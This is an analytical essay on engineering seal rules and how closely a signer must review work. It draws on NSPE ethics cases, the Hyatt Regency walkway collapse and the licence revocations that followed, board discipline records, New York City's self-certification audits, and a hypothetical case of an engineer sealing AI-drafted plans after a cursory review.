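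The BER was more cautious in Case 20-6 itself. An engineer who specialized in electrical work had signed a state application for equipment that also needed mechanical and structural design. A building manager who had followed the project had never heard of him. The BER would not conclude that the engineer was plan stamping without knowing more about his role, and noted that some boards let engineers seal documents they have "critically examined and evaluated". It advised the manager to ask the engineer and the manufacturer what the engineer had done.

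### How the required depth of review changed

A rule that requires review must specify how closely the signer has to look. The BER considered a simple version of this problem in NSPE's *Signature of Responsible Engineer on Plans*, Case 64-7. In a state health department, an assistant sanitary engineer reviewed most of the plans for new water and sewage plants, but approvals went out over the signature of his superior, the district engineer. When the district engineer was away, office policy was for the assistant to sign the district engineer's name, even though the district engineer had never seen the plans.

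The BER held that signing another engineer's name was unethical, and that permitting or requiring it was equally so. A superior could sign for work that subordinates had prepared or reviewed if he was familiar with the work and had checked it. When the assistant reviewed plans alone, only he should sign. The office could still print the district engineer's name on the approval to show whose general authority it rested on, as long as the assistant's name and signature followed.

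A competent engineer had checked these plans, so the defect was in the signature. It presented the district engineer to the applicant as answerable for another engineer's judgment and concealed whose judgment it was. To correct this, the office only had to put the right name on the page, which took no extra review time.

The chief engineer in Case 86-2 sealed his staff's plans on trust. According to NSPE, he did what a chief engineer should do during a project, including reviewing elements of each design as it progressed. But he did not check the designs in detail, which he considered impossible because the firm had so many projects under way at once.

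The BER concluded that it was unethical for him to seal plans that he had not prepared, or had not "checked and reviewed in detail". Part of its argument went too far. It inferred from dictionary definitions of "direction" and "control" that an engineer might have to perform every task personally to seal the plans. That would rule out delegation, which the BER called crucial to a large firm in the same opinion.

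Its practical advice was more useful. Registered engineers had prepared some of the plans but had not sealed them, and the BER pointed to the rule in NSPE's code that the engineers who prepare each technical segment should seal it. Plans by unlicensed graduates needed the direct supervision of a registered engineer, who would then seal them. As in the health department, someone who knew the work would sign instead.

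After engineers protested, the BER used Case 90-6 to revise its conclusion about the chief engineer to match ordinary practice. The case concerned computer-aided drafting and design (CADD). One engineer sealed documents he had prepared on a CADD system, and another sealed CADD work by people under his direction and control. The BER found both ethical. NSPE records that the BER also wrote that the chief engineer could have sealed plans prepared by others as long as he had checked and reviewed them "in some detail". It explained that the code must not impose "an impossible or idealistic standard".

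The BER called this a clarification, not a reversal. But the chief engineer had clearly failed the 1986 standard, and he could make a good case that he met the 1990 standard because he had reviewed elements of each design.

Two later cases involved technicians. In one, Case 91-8 as described by NSPE, technicians inspected sites for a fuel company, took samples and photographs, and drafted preliminary reports. The engineer who certified the evaluations never visited the sites. The BER approved, provided the engineer reviewed the material carefully and in detail. Even a very careful review of the file would miss a patch of stained soil that no technician had photographed or sampled.

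NSPE's *Signing/Sealing Documents Following Company Reorganization* (1997), Case 97-7, concerns a utility company technician who had become skilled at designing small single-story buildings. His supervising engineer moved to another department but kept directing his work and reviewing all of his documents before sealing them. The BER approved of this too, although the technician no longer formally reported to the engineer. The opinion also describes Case 91-8 as taking "a contrary position" to Case 86-2, which seems inconsistent with the earlier claim that nothing had been reversed.

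The wording of the standard has continued to shift:

| Case | Who did the work | What the BER expected of the signer |
|---|---|---|
| 64-7 | Subordinates | To be "familiar with" the work and to have checked it |
| 86-2 | Licensed engineers and unlicensed graduates | To have checked and reviewed it "in detail" |
| 90-6 | People using CADD under the signer's direction | To have checked and reviewed it "in some detail" |
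| 91-8 | Technicians inspecting sites | A "careful and detailed review" |
| 97-7 | A technician designing small buildings | Day-to-day control, and review of all the documents |
| 20-2 | An engineer under the signer's supervision | To have directed the design and reviewed the drawings "in detail" |

NSPE's text of the opinion in Case 20-2, the dispute over utility-line drawings, shows that the BER quoted the 1990 phrase accurately but left out the word "some" when it applied the precedent, without explaining why. An engineer who wants to know how much checking the society expects can therefore find support for either version.

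### Was the BER right to lower the standard?

The main argument for the change is that an engineer may not have time to check every project in detail. Suppose a chief engineer seals the plans for 60 projects a year, and a detailed check of each would take 50 hours. He would need 3,000 hours, but a full working year has about 2,000. His review capacity (the amount of work he can check to a given depth in a given time) is therefore 40 projects a year, even if he does nothing else. At ten hours a project, he needs only 600 hours and can spend the rest of the year on early design decisions, where his experience may prevent more errors than a late check would find.

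The BER also argued that if most competent engineers break a rule, breaking it no longer distinguishes dangerous engineers from competent ones, and people may stop taking the rest of the code seriously.

But detailed review was impossible only because the firm had put so many projects under one man's seal. The registered engineers who prepared some of the plans could have sealed their own work, as the BER had recommended. The firm would have had to pay for more supervisors to handle the unlicensed graduates' plans, but a firm that cannot afford to have its designs checked is taking on too much work. The BER could have dropped its overly literal reading of "control" and still required detailed review.

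Another difficulty is that a standard tied to prevailing practice can weaken as workloads grow. If the firm grows to 240 projects a year and its chief engineer still spends 600 hours on review, each project gets two and a half hours. He can say he checked every one in some detail. If other firms do the same, two and a half hours becomes the prevailing practice, and a code that follows practice will accept it.

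Besides review in "some detail," BER Case 90-6 required the signer to be competent, to take full responsibility, and to direct, control and review the work carefully. An engineer who shaped a design from the start can check the finished drawings faster than a stranger can, so a lighter final review is reasonable. A lighter review is much harder to defend for adopted work, where it is the signer's only control. That may be why New York and Utah ask for a "thorough" review in those cases.

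### Whether a good record can replace checking

The chief engineer's defense was that he had hired capable people and trusted them. Such trust is useful for deciding what to check. Suppose two designers each produce 50 sets of plans a year, and one makes a serious error in 1 percent of them and the other in 10 percent. On average, 5.5 of the 100 sets are flawed. Their reviewer has time to check half the sets, and finds four-fifths of the errors in those she checks. If she divides her time equally between the designers, she catches 2.2 errors on average and 3.3 get through. If she checks only the weaker designer's plans, she catches 4 on average and 1.5 get through.

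She has then sealed the better designer's 50 sets unread. She would have approved them whatever they contained, so she is a rubber stamp for them, even though 99 percent are sound. The client benefits from the designer's skill but gets no extra protection from her seal. If the designer is licensed, the designer's own seal would be more accurate. If not, no licensed person has checked the plans.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If 6 percent of a designer's plan sets contained serious errors, a reviewer who caught every error would still find none in 50 sets about one time in twenty, and a reviewer who missed some would find none more often. The record applies only to similar work. The technician in Case 97-7 had shown that he could design small single-story buildings, which is little evidence that he could design a three-story one.

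Once a reviewer stops checking a designer's work, new work adds no evidence that the designer is reliable. Further sets will appear clean because nobody is looking for mistakes, and a designer who has grown careless will seem as reliable as before until something fails. A reviewer who relies on a designer's record therefore has to keep checking some of that designer's work. In Case 97-7, the engineer kept reviewing all of the technician's work, although the technician needed little supervision. None of the BER opinions from 86-2 onward accepts confidence in staff as a substitute for review.

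In Case 90-6, NSPE's BER applied the same caution to software, warning that an engineer might be tempted to accept a computer's solution without fully understanding it because the system had worked well before. A more recent disciplinary case appears in the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' list of actions from its November 2024 meeting. Another jurisdiction had disciplined an engineer for, among other things, lacking adequate technical knowledge of the software used for a post-tensioned concrete design, in which tightened steel cables strengthen the concrete. He had also sealed inadequate plans and work that was not under his control.

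Conventional design software deserves more trust than a person in one respect, because a program that performs a fixed calculation always gives the same answer for the same inputs. An engineer who has tested it on one roof therefore learns something reliable about how it will handle a similar one, and can then concentrate on the spans, loads and site conditions that someone typed in.

### High-volume sealing before AI

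Roof trusses, the triangular wooden frames that hold up most house roofs, show how engineers came to seal software output in bulk. Truss plants often have no engineer on staff. A technician enters the spans and loads into a program from the company that supplies the metal connector plates. If a building department requires sealed drawings, the plant sends the job electronically to that company's engineers.

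The 2003 version of the Florida Administrative Code's *Design of Structures Utilizing Prefabricated Wood Trusses* lets an engineer seal one cover or index sheet instead of every drawing in the package. The sheet must identify the project, the building code and the design loads, and list every drawing with its date and number. It must also name any computer program used for the engineering, which would help an investigator trace the affected roofs if the program proved faulty. The rule does not specify how much of each drawing to check or how to test the program, so Florida's general requirement of responsible charge has to cover both.

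The industry and its regulators have argued more about what a truss seal covers than about how fast engineers apply it. A truss that is strong enough on its own can still fail if the builder puts it in the wrong place or leaves out the bracing. *Sealed Truss Placement Diagrams Revisited* (2009), a trade article in SBC Magazine, explains that on residential projects the truss engineer is responsible only for the single truss on each drawing. The diagram showing where the trusses go is usually prepared without that engineer's supervision, and in most states the engineer could not legally seal it.

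North Carolina's board still wanted placement plans sealed. It held that a truss engineer who sealed the plan, if he or she was the only engineer on the job, was responsible for the loads the roof put on the structure below. The industry objected that this went well beyond a truss designer's normal work. According to SBC Magazine, the board then agreed to accept a statement limiting the truss engineer's responsibility, provided that another engineer followed the critical loads down to the foundation. This was a sensible compromise, because it kept people from taking the truss engineer's seal to mean that the whole house had been checked, and it ensured that someone checked the path of the loads.

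In *Improving the Practice of Residential Wood Truss Roof Systems* (STRUCTURE magazine), an engineer goes further and proposes that every truss manufacturer employ engineers to oversee all projects, calculate the loads on each truss and prepare a bracing plan. He would also end the practice of stamping only individual truss drawings. His proposal would make roofs safer if the added engineers had time to do the work, but it would also make trusses more expensive.

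Home solar installations raise similar problems, since one company may put much the same panels on hundreds of different roofs. In the online forum post *PE stamp fees*, Arias asked other engineers what to charge for stamping residential solar plans when his company had slightly more than 50 jobs a month. One post is weak evidence about the industry, but the number helps in judging what careful review would involve. Fifty jobs a month is between two and three each working day, which gives an engineer with no other duties a little over three hours for each. That could be enough for a simple roof if someone has measured the rafters properly, but ten minutes from an engineer with other work would not be.

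A Minnesota disciplinary case shows what a hurried or careless review could miss. It concerned an engineer's plans for rooftop solar panels, and another licensed engineer later assessed damage to the roof. The plans cited the state's residential code but did not indicate that anyone had analyzed whether the existing roof could carry the panels' weight and the wind loads, as that code requires. The findings concern the missing analysis, and they would be just as serious if the engineer had signed no other plans that year.

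Repetition across reports can be a sign of trouble. PDH Academy (2020), a continuing education provider for engineers, describes a Florida licensee who signed and sealed foundation stabilization reports for various homes in 2013 and 2014. The data in the reports was virtually identical, and the licensee was charged with negligence. Two neighboring houses may stand on similar soil and need the same repair, so some repetition is harmless, but measurements from different houses should differ. A homeowner or building official who saw only one report would have had no reason to suspect that its figures came from somewhere else.

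## How sealing rules have been enforced

At the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, an engineer sealed a drawing that nobody had checked, and an error in it became part of the building before anyone noticed. On July 17, 1981, about a year after the hotel opened, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The engineer whose seal was on the structural plans and the engineer who ran the project both later lost their licenses.

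### Why the walkways fell

Three walkways crossed the hotel's atrium, at the second, third and fourth floors. The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the atrium roof, through the fourth-floor walkway, to the second-floor walkway. Each walkway rested on steel crossbeams, and a nut and washer on a rod held up each end of each beam.

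Havens Steel Company, the steel fabricator, asked to replace each long rod with two shorter ones. One would run from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the other from the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. The total weight hanging from the roof would stay the same, but the load on the nut under the fourth-floor beam would double.

Let W be the load that each walkway puts on one rod. With a continuous rod, the second-floor nut transfers its load directly to the rod, so the fourth-floor nut supports only the fourth-floor walkway's load, W. With two rods, the second-floor walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam, so the nut under that beam supports both loads, 2W. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's hands have to hold two people.

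A federal team calculated in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982) that one span of walkway, with the crowd the building code assumed, would weigh about 40,700 pounds. Each beam carried half of the span on either side, or one full span in total, and divided that load between two rods, so each rod's share, W, was about 20,300 pounds. As a safety margin, the code also required a connection to hold until the load reached at least 1.67 times the design load.

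| Fourth-floor connection, in pounds | One continuous rod | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20,300 | 40,700 |
| Strength expected under the code | 33,900 | 68,000 |
| Average strength, estimated from tests | 20,500 | 18,600 |

The connection as originally designed had about 60 percent of the strength it should have had, and as built it had about 27 percent. The empty walkways put a load of about 18,900 pounds on the most heavily loaded connection, slightly more than its estimated strength of 18,200 pounds. That estimate could be off by some 2,000 pounds either way, which may explain how the walkways stood for a year. The people on them that evening added at most about 2,500 pounds to that load.

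### Who checked the connection

The engineering firm G.C.E. International had taken on all the structural engineering for the hotel. Its president, Jack Gillum, put his seal on the structural plans. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, ran the daily work under Gillum's direct supervision. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988) describes four occasions on which Gillum and Duncan could have found the weak connection.

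Duncan's structural drawing made the connection look fully designed. He later testified that he meant Havens, the fabricator, to design it. Engineers sometimes left connections to the fabricator, but they were supposed to make this clear on the drawing, and Duncan left out load figures that Havens would have needed. Havens assumed that Duncan had designed the connection. Rechtien (2014) points out in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* that either of them could have designed it, but neither did because the drawing was ambiguous. Gillum sealed the drawing without reviewing it or making sure someone else had.

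When Havens proposed the two rods, Duncan agreed. One of the architects contacted him about the change, and Duncan said it was structurally sound, although he had not done the calculations needed to know that. The engineers later argued that the architect had asked only about the appearance of the rods. The court doubted that an architect would consult a structural engineer about appearance.

Havens then sent G.C.E. its shop drawings, which show a fabricator's workers how to cut and assemble the steel. A G.C.E. technician compared the sizes and materials of the parts with those in the design drawings. He asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two. Duncan told him the new arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept."

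The technician had noticed the dangerous change and taken it to Duncan, who was supposed to be able to judge it. Duncan could have found the problem by sketching the assembled parts and adding up the loads. Engineers normally checked how such parts fitted together, and G.C.E.'s own procedures called for a detailed check of such connections. Duncan did neither, and he and Gillum approved the drawings. The contractor and the architect also stamped them as reviewed, so the drawings carried three marks of review. Duncan had not calculated the connection's strength, so he would presumably have approved an even weaker one just as readily.

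The last chance came during construction, when part of the atrium roof collapsed because of poor workmanship. While investigating, Duncan and Gillum found errors elsewhere in the atrium, in their own drawings and their reviews of shop drawings. The owner and architect then paid G.C.E. an additional fee to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to personally look at every connection in the hotel. The construction manager asked for an inspection of the walkway steel, including the connections, and Duncan later told him it had been done. The firm reported to the architects in writing that it had checked the suspended bridges and found them satisfactory, but its engineers had checked only the roof steel.

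This false assurance was probably worse than none, because without the responsible firm's report that the walkways were sound, the owner might have hired another engineer to look at them.

### The findings against Duncan and Gillum

Missouri's licensing board filed its complaint in February 1984. The state's Administrative Hearing Commission heard evidence for 27 days and found, in a 442-page decision, that the board could discipline both engineers and the firm. The board revoked all three certificates, and a trial court and then the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations.

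The Commission found Duncan grossly negligent in preparing the structural drawing and in failing to review the shop drawings. It defined gross negligence as conduct that shows "a conscious indifference to a professional duty." It also found him guilty of misconduct for assuring the architects that the two-rod connection was safe when he did not know whether it was.

The Commission found that Gillum had sealed the drawing without reviewing it or ensuring that someone had, and that he had failed to make sure the shop drawings were adequately reviewed. It also found that he acted unprofessionally by refusing to accept responsibility for the whole engineering project. Separately, it held him responsible for everything Duncan had done wrong, because his seal was on the plans.

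The appeals court reversed one finding against Gillum. The Commission had found him guilty of misconduct over the atrium check that never took place, but the board had not included that charge in its complaint. The court said the evidence fully supported the finding, and it still used that evidence to judge Gillum's attitude to his duties. The reversal did not change his penalty.

### Why Gillum could not pass the duty on

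Gillum argued that structural engineers customarily relied on fabricators to design connections. He also testified that he had no authority over Havens's employees and so could not accept responsibility for their drawings. This argument has some appeal, because the rules on responsible charge tie responsibility to control. But G.C.E. had to approve the shop drawings before Havens could use them, so Gillum's firm could have rejected the connection without any authority over Havens's employees.

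The court relied mainly on the licensing statute. Gillum, like Bruce Bird in the later warehouse case, had sealed plans without attaching a disclaimer, which in Missouri made him responsible for the whole engineering project. The statute also exempted fabricators' employees from licensing. If an engineer could transfer the duty to a fabricator, people the board had no power to discipline might make decisions that needed an engineer's judgment.

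The court therefore called the duty non-delegable, meaning that an engineer may give the work to others but remains responsible for it. Gillum didn't have to check every bolt himself, and he could have avoided the finding about the unreviewed drawing by making sure that someone reviewed it. But if that reviewer had been grossly negligent, under the court's reasoning, the board could still have disciplined Gillum.

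That rule is harsh, and Gillum cited cases in which courts had refused to punish real estate brokers for their employees' misconduct. The court replied that licensing discipline exists to protect the public and that the engineering statute, unlike the brokers' statutes, clearly imposed this responsibility. Protecting the public is a good reason to remove a supervisor who ignores his duties, but a weaker reason to remove one who supervised carefully and was deceived. Gillum had serious failings of his own, so the court did not have to decide what penalty a blameless supervisor would deserve.

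The court also held that professional custom did not excuse the engineers, because a custom cannot override a statute. Two years later, in Case 90-6, NSPE's BER relaxed its standard to match ordinary practice. An engineer who followed common practice might therefore meet that standard and still lose their license.

G.C.E.'s checking procedure would have protected the public if anyone had followed it. Because no one did, it became evidence against the firm. Rechtien concludes that a policy a firm does not follow may be worse than no policy. It would be unfortunate if firms responded by writing down fewer checks, and doing so would not have helped G.C.E., because its contract and the statute required the shop drawing review whatever its own manual said.

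The engineers also pointed out that the rods themselves had not failed, so leaving high-strength steel off the drawings had not caused the collapse. The court answered that causation matters in a lawsuit for damages but not in a disciplinary case. The engineers had breached their duty by the time the builders used the approved design in the hotel, and the board could have disciplined them even if the walkways had never fallen.

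The board filed its complaint two and a half years after the collapse. The third-floor walkway, which had a similar connection, did not fall that night but was likely to fail at some point in the building's life. There is no sign that anyone had complained about it.

### Three cases in seven lists

Most discipline concerns much smaller matters. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors publishes a list of its actions after each quarterly meeting. The seven lists from February 2025 through August 2026 contain 36 entries.

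| Violation | Entries | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| A licensee sealed work that he had neither done nor supervised | 3 | From a reprimand with an ethics course to a two-year suspension |
| Someone used a licensee's seal without permission | 6 | An order to stop, and $500 to $4,000 |
| Other violations, such as misleading surveys or unreported training | 27 | Various |

In the most serious of the three sealing cases, the board suspended a Houston engineer's license for two years but allowed him to practice on probation during the second year. He also had to take an ethics course and pay $2,000. A land surveyor received a reprimand and a $1,000 penalty. The board reprimanded another engineer and required him to take an ethics course after a different jurisdiction had disciplined him.

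All three had also broken other rules. The Houston engineer had helped an unlicensed person or business to practice engineering, the surveyor had made misleading statements, and the third man had produced a deficient report. This suggests that boards tend to discover unsupervised sealing while investigating something else, though three cases are too few to be sure.

The count depends on how the board words its charges. Two more engineers and another surveyor helped unlicensed people or firms to practice, possibly by lending their seals, but the summaries do not mention how. The lists also leave out the mildest cases because, under the Texas Administrative Code's *Enforcement Actions for Violations of the Acts or Board Rules*, the board publishes its enforcement actions except for informal reprimands.

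A Florida case shows how a count like this could miss unreviewed work. According to the Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Silvio S.H. Ho* (2025), an engineer sealed materially deficient electrical, air-conditioning and plumbing plans for a commercial project. He was charged with negligence and agreed to give up his Florida license. He may have designed the systems badly himself or sealed someone else's bad design without reading it. The plans alone were enough to prove negligence, so the board didn't need to find out which.

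Penalties can also depend on whether the licensee cooperates. The Washington State Board of Registration for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Disciplinary Actions* (2026) lists four engineers and surveyors who settled with the board in 2025 and 2026 and received suspensions of one to three years. The board put all four suspensions on hold as long as the licensee paid a fine of $2,500 or $5,000 and met any other terms. Six others lost their licenses for five or ten years through default orders, which boards typically issue when someone does not answer the charges.

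In February 2025 the board suspended one of the six, a surveyor, for ten years. He had supervised work improperly and misused his seal, but he had also missed training, done poor surveys and failed to respond to clients, so his case doesn't show what penalty improper sealing alone would bring. The licensees who defaulted may also have committed worse violations than those who settled. Even so, answering the board's letters is the safer choice for a Washington licensee who has sealed unsupervised work.

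### Stolen and forged seals

The Texas lists contain twice as many cases of people using someone else's seal as of licensees sealing unsupervised work. A seal is supposed to mean that an engineer has looked at the work and agreed to answer for it. When a seal is forged, the engineer it names has not agreed to this, and quite possibly no engineer has looked at the work.

A case in Oklahoma involved a former employee's seal. In April 2025, the state health department received an application to build a public bathing place at an apartment complex. The application named a licensed engineer who had left the design firm in September 2023. The signature did not match the one on file with the licensing board, the seal looked altered, and the email address was from the firm rather than the engineer's own. The engineer complained to the board in June.

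The firm did not answer the board's questions or its subpoenas. After a hearing in January 2026, the board proposed fines of $20,000 each for the firm and its principal, both of whom it had already fined in 2010. The Oklahoma Attorney General approved the action in *Oklahoma State Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors 2026-14A* (2026). These fines are much larger than the Texas ones, probably in part because of the firm's history and its failure to respond.

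Forgery of engineers' seals used to be rare and local in Maryland, according to the Maryland State Board for Professional Engineers' *Illegal Use of Seals and Registration Numbers*, but the board has seen a significant increase in recent years. Some complaints involve Fiverr and Upwork, where people hire freelancers from around the world. In one case, a freelancer misused the seals of three engineers, and investigators traced the freelancer to Bangladesh, where a state licensing board has little power.

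NCEES has set up a working group on fraudulent seals, according to its *Minutes of the Participating Organizations Liaison Council* (2026). The organization's chief executive said in its newsletter in August 2026 that fraudulent seals and documents were a growing issue.

The Maryland board recommends digital signatures, which are harder to copy than the image of a stamp. It also suggests contacting every licensed professional named on a project to confirm their involvement. Both measures help establish who signed, but a valid digital signature doesn't show that the signer read the drawing. A phone call could reveal more if the caller also asked the engineer questions about the design.

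Forgery is probably easier to discover than plan stamping by a willing engineer. If a building official calls the engineer named on a forged drawing, the engineer will say the seal is fake and has good reason to complain. An engineer who sells the use of a seal will tell the official that everything is in order, because both the engineer and the buyer want to keep the arrangement secret. So the six forgery cases in Texas, compared with three of unsupervised sealing, don't show that forgery is more common.

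### How boards find out

Boards depend heavily on complaints. In the Washington board's recent summaries, every case with a stated origin began with a complaint, often about late work, a faulty survey or a failure to communicate. Clients notice these problems, but a homeowner who wants a permit quickly and gets sealed plans the next morning is likely to be pleased, even if the engineer never opened the file.

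People also file complaints for personal reasons. In *Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects*, the complaint came from an architect in a dispute over his fee. Such a complaint can still expose a real violation, but what a board learns about then depends on which people happen to be in disputes.

Five of the 36 Texas entries concern people whom another jurisdiction had already disciplined. Disciplining them again in Texas keeps a licensee from escaping a penalty by moving, but it doesn't uncover new violations.

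Other cases come to light because of obvious defects or structural failures, so careless work is more likely to be discovered when it is also wrong. If an engineer seals a good drafter's plans without reading them, the building will usually stand, and neither the owner nor the building official will see a reason to investigate.

Audits can find cases that nobody has a reason to report, because an official picks documents to examine whether or not anyone has complained. Only one of the 36 entries on the Texas board's August 2026 list mentions an audit, and none mentions an audit of sealed drawings. That one entry concerns an engineer who did not respond during an audit of her continuing education. Recalculating a roof is more important than checking a training certificate, but it takes much more work.

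### New York City's audits of self-certified plans

New York City has audited sealed plans for many years. Normally a city examiner reviews building plans before the city issues a permit. Since 1995, engineers and architects have been able to skip that review on many projects by certifying that their own plans comply with the law. The city introduced self-certification to reduce a backlog, according to Insurance Journal's *‘Self-Certified’ NYC Building Plans Rife With Violations* (2008).

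The professional's certification replaces the city's examination. A bulletin from the New York City Department of Buildings (2025) explains that accepting a self-certified plan has the same force as approving it after a full review, and that the department relies on the truth of the professional's statements. The department's procedures called for audits of at least 20 percent of self-certified applications to check those statements, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Internal Audit Review of Professionally Certified Building Applications* (2003).

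In 2006 the department audited 600 permits for self-certified new buildings and sent warnings that it might revoke the permit in 41 percent of cases, according to Architectural Record. In 2007 the figure was 51 percent. The 2008 Insurance Journal article, citing the New York Post, reported that the department had recently checked 869 self-certified plans and raised objections to 727, or 84 percent.

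These percentages do not all measure the same thing, and an objection is presumably less serious than a threat to revoke a permit. But even the lowest percentage is alarming for plans that a licensed professional had certified as lawful. Architectural Record's *Should Architects Self-Certify Building Plans* reports that 57 percent of self-certified plans for new buildings in 2006 did not comply with building codes, compared with the 41 percent that drew warnings that year. If the 600 permits were a random sample, the true share that drew warnings was probably within about 4 percentage points of 41.

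A failed audit doesn't prove that the professional hadn't reviewed the plans. Architectural Record describes a Brooklyn architect who got around height limits by labeling whole floors as mezzanines. He knew what was on his drawings, so a more careful review would not have helped. Other professionals may have read an ambiguous zoning rule differently from the city or left out a required form. Plans that a professional certified unread would also pass if a good colleague had prepared them. The audits measured how often certified plans broke the rules, but not how often professionals certified plans without reviewing them.

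A second study, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings’ Controls over the Processing of Construction Permits*, found that the department was auditing only about half of the applications it was supposed to. The Real Deal's *Buildings Department audits plunge as agency closes loophole* (2022) reported that by fiscal year 2022 the department was auditing 1.6 percent of permit applications for compliance with the construction code, down from 13.4 percent three years earlier. Between 56 and 61 percent of permitted jobs were self-certified throughout that period.

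The department explained that professionals using its old system could leave out important information and call it an oversight if the department noticed. The new online system refuses incomplete applications, so many of the errors that auditors used to find can no longer occur. This is an improvement because it prevents some errors in every application, whereas audits find them only in a sample. But the system will still accept a false number in a required field. Nearly half of the jobs audited in 2022 led to warnings that the professional might lose the right to self-certify, compared with 29 to 44 percent in the four years before. The 2022 jobs came from the few types of project still in the old system, so they are weak evidence about the new one.

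The lower audit rate makes a professional much less likely to be caught. Suppose an architect self-certifies 20 plans a year and the department chooses plans to audit at random. If it audits 20 percent of plans, the chance that none of the architect's plans is audited that year is 0.8^20, or about 1 percent. That chance rises to about 6 percent at an audit rate of 13.4 percent, and to about 72 percent at a rate of 1.6 percent. At the lowest rate, an architect who never checks anything could expect to go several years without an audit.

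The department could make up some of the difference by auditing the plans most likely to be bad. *Risk based auditing and self certified plans* (citymeetings.nyc, 2024) describes a city council hearing at which officials were considering an approach that takes account of past violations and debts owed. This should find more bad plans per audit if those violations and debts predict bad plans. The department would still have to audit some plans at random to learn how common bad plans are across the city, because a sample of likely offenders would not show that.

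An audit also has to lead to consequences. At least 23 engineers and architects gave up the right to self-certify in 2022 after the department accused them of breaking the program's rules. They could still seal plans and submit them for normal review, so the penalty was proportionate for someone whose certifications are unreliable. Fewer cases went further. In 2007, when half of the audited new-building permits received warnings, the department's special investigators referred seven cases of possible abuse to the state, which controls professional licenses.

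### How much improper sealing goes undetected

The disciplinary record shows that boards enforce the duties attached to a seal. They suspend people for sealing work they did not supervise, and Gillum lost his license. But the number of cases depends on both how many violations occur and what share of them a board discovers. Three cases in Texas would be expected if 30 licensees had broken the rule and the board caught one in ten, or if 3,000 had broken it and the board caught one in a thousand. The disciplinary lists contain no evidence about which figure is closer.

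A rise in cases would be just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that more engineers were sealing work they hadn't read or that the board had hired another investigator.

The chance of discovery also affects how well the rules deter people. Suppose a board discovers one in every 500 improperly sealed documents, and being caught costs the engineer $20,000 in penalties and lost work. The expected cost of sealing a document unread is then $40, while a proper review might take ten hours. Most engineers have better reasons than a board's penalties to check their work, since a mistake could get them sued, damage their reputations or injure someone. But an engineer who disregards those risks has little to fear from the board until something goes wrong.

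A lack of collapses is weak evidence that engineers are checking what they seal, because safety margins can hide their mistakes for decades. Margaret Whelan, who directs Arizona's optometry board, writes in an essay in the NCEES newsletter that the greatest success of regulatory investigations is silence, meaning that bridges do not collapse and patients do not suffer malpractice. Successful deterrence does have this effect, but nobody can count the accidents it prevents.

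In the Hyatt Regency's original design, for example, the connections had about 60 percent of the strength the building code required, and Gillum had sealed the drawing without anyone reviewing it. Marshall and colleagues nevertheless concluded that those connections could have carried the people on the walkways on the evening of the collapse. If Havens had never asked to change the rods, the walkways might still have been standing years later, and the board would have had no reason to look at Gillum's seal.

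## How boards apply the rules to AI-generated work

Boards have mostly responded to AI with advice, much of which repeats the ordinary sealing rules. Those rules are harder to apply when software makes the design choices and a licensee first sees them minutes later. NSPE's ethics panel, the Board of Ethical Review (BER), considered this problem in Case 24-2, in which a hypothetical engineer uses AI for two jobs and properly checks only one.

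### One engineer, a report and a set of plans

Engineer A, an environmental engineer, has monitored the groundwater at a site for more than a year. A client wants plans for modifying the site's groundwater infrastructure and a report on a newly recognized contaminant, with an analysis of the site's data. Engineer A is technically strong but less confident as a writer, and used to rely on a supervisor, Engineer B, to review drafts. Engineer B has just retired, so Engineer A uses AI software to write the report and draft the plans. The drafting software is new to the market, and Engineer A has never used it before.

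For the report, Engineer A enters the client's information, refines the draft with a few prompts, checks key facts against journal articles and searches the web for text that matches the software's phrasing. For the plans, Engineer A gives the generated layouts and specifications a cursory review and adjusts some elements to suit the site. Engineer A seals both documents without mentioning AI. The client is satisfied with the report, apart from minor edits, though it reads as if two people wrote it. But the client finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack key safety features that local regulations require.

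NSPE's BER concluded that the report had stayed under Engineer A's direction and control, because Engineer A knew the subject and had checked the text much as one would check an intern's draft. But it found that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans. The BER did not object to AI drafting tools themselves, but it wanted AI-generated technical work to get at least as much scrutiny as human work.

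The BER seems to have held the two documents to different standards. It judged the plans partly by NSPE's position statement, under which reviewing documents after they are prepared, without involvement in the design, does not count as responsible charge. Engineer A also reviewed the report after the software had written it, so the report would fail the same standard unless a few refining prompts count as involvement.

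A better reason for treating the report and the plans differently is that they need different kinds of checking. The report's AI-written introduction consisted mainly of facts about a compound, which a careful reader can check against journal articles. A set of plans can be dangerous because of an omission, such as a missing shutoff valve, which a reviewer will notice only by knowing that a valve belongs there. The BER did not make this argument, and it left open whether a thorough review of the finished plans would have been enough.

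The BER inferred from the errors in the plans that Engineer A's review had been insufficient. Better software might have produced sound plans, which would have given the BER no evidence that the review was cursory. As AI tools improve, boards that rely on visible errors will catch fewer people who approve work without checking it, even if more people do so.

Engineer A was also at fault for leaving technical citations out of the report and for sharing the client's data without permission. The BER reasoned that entering the data into an "open-source" AI interface amounted to making it public. This misunderstands the term "open-source", which means that anyone may read and reuse the software's code. A firm can run such software on its own computers without sending data anywhere. Asking the client first is still good advice for any AI service that runs on someone else's computers.

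The opinion is inconsistent about whether Engineer A should have told the client about the AI. The discussion finds that AI shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure under the duty to credit other people's work. The conclusion finds that engineers should consider disclosing AI use but have no obligation to do so unless the contract requires it. Credit is an odd basis for such a duty, because software doesn't benefit from recognition. A more practical reason for disclosure is that a client who knows new software generated the plans can ask how the engineer checked them.

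### The highway design CD-ROM

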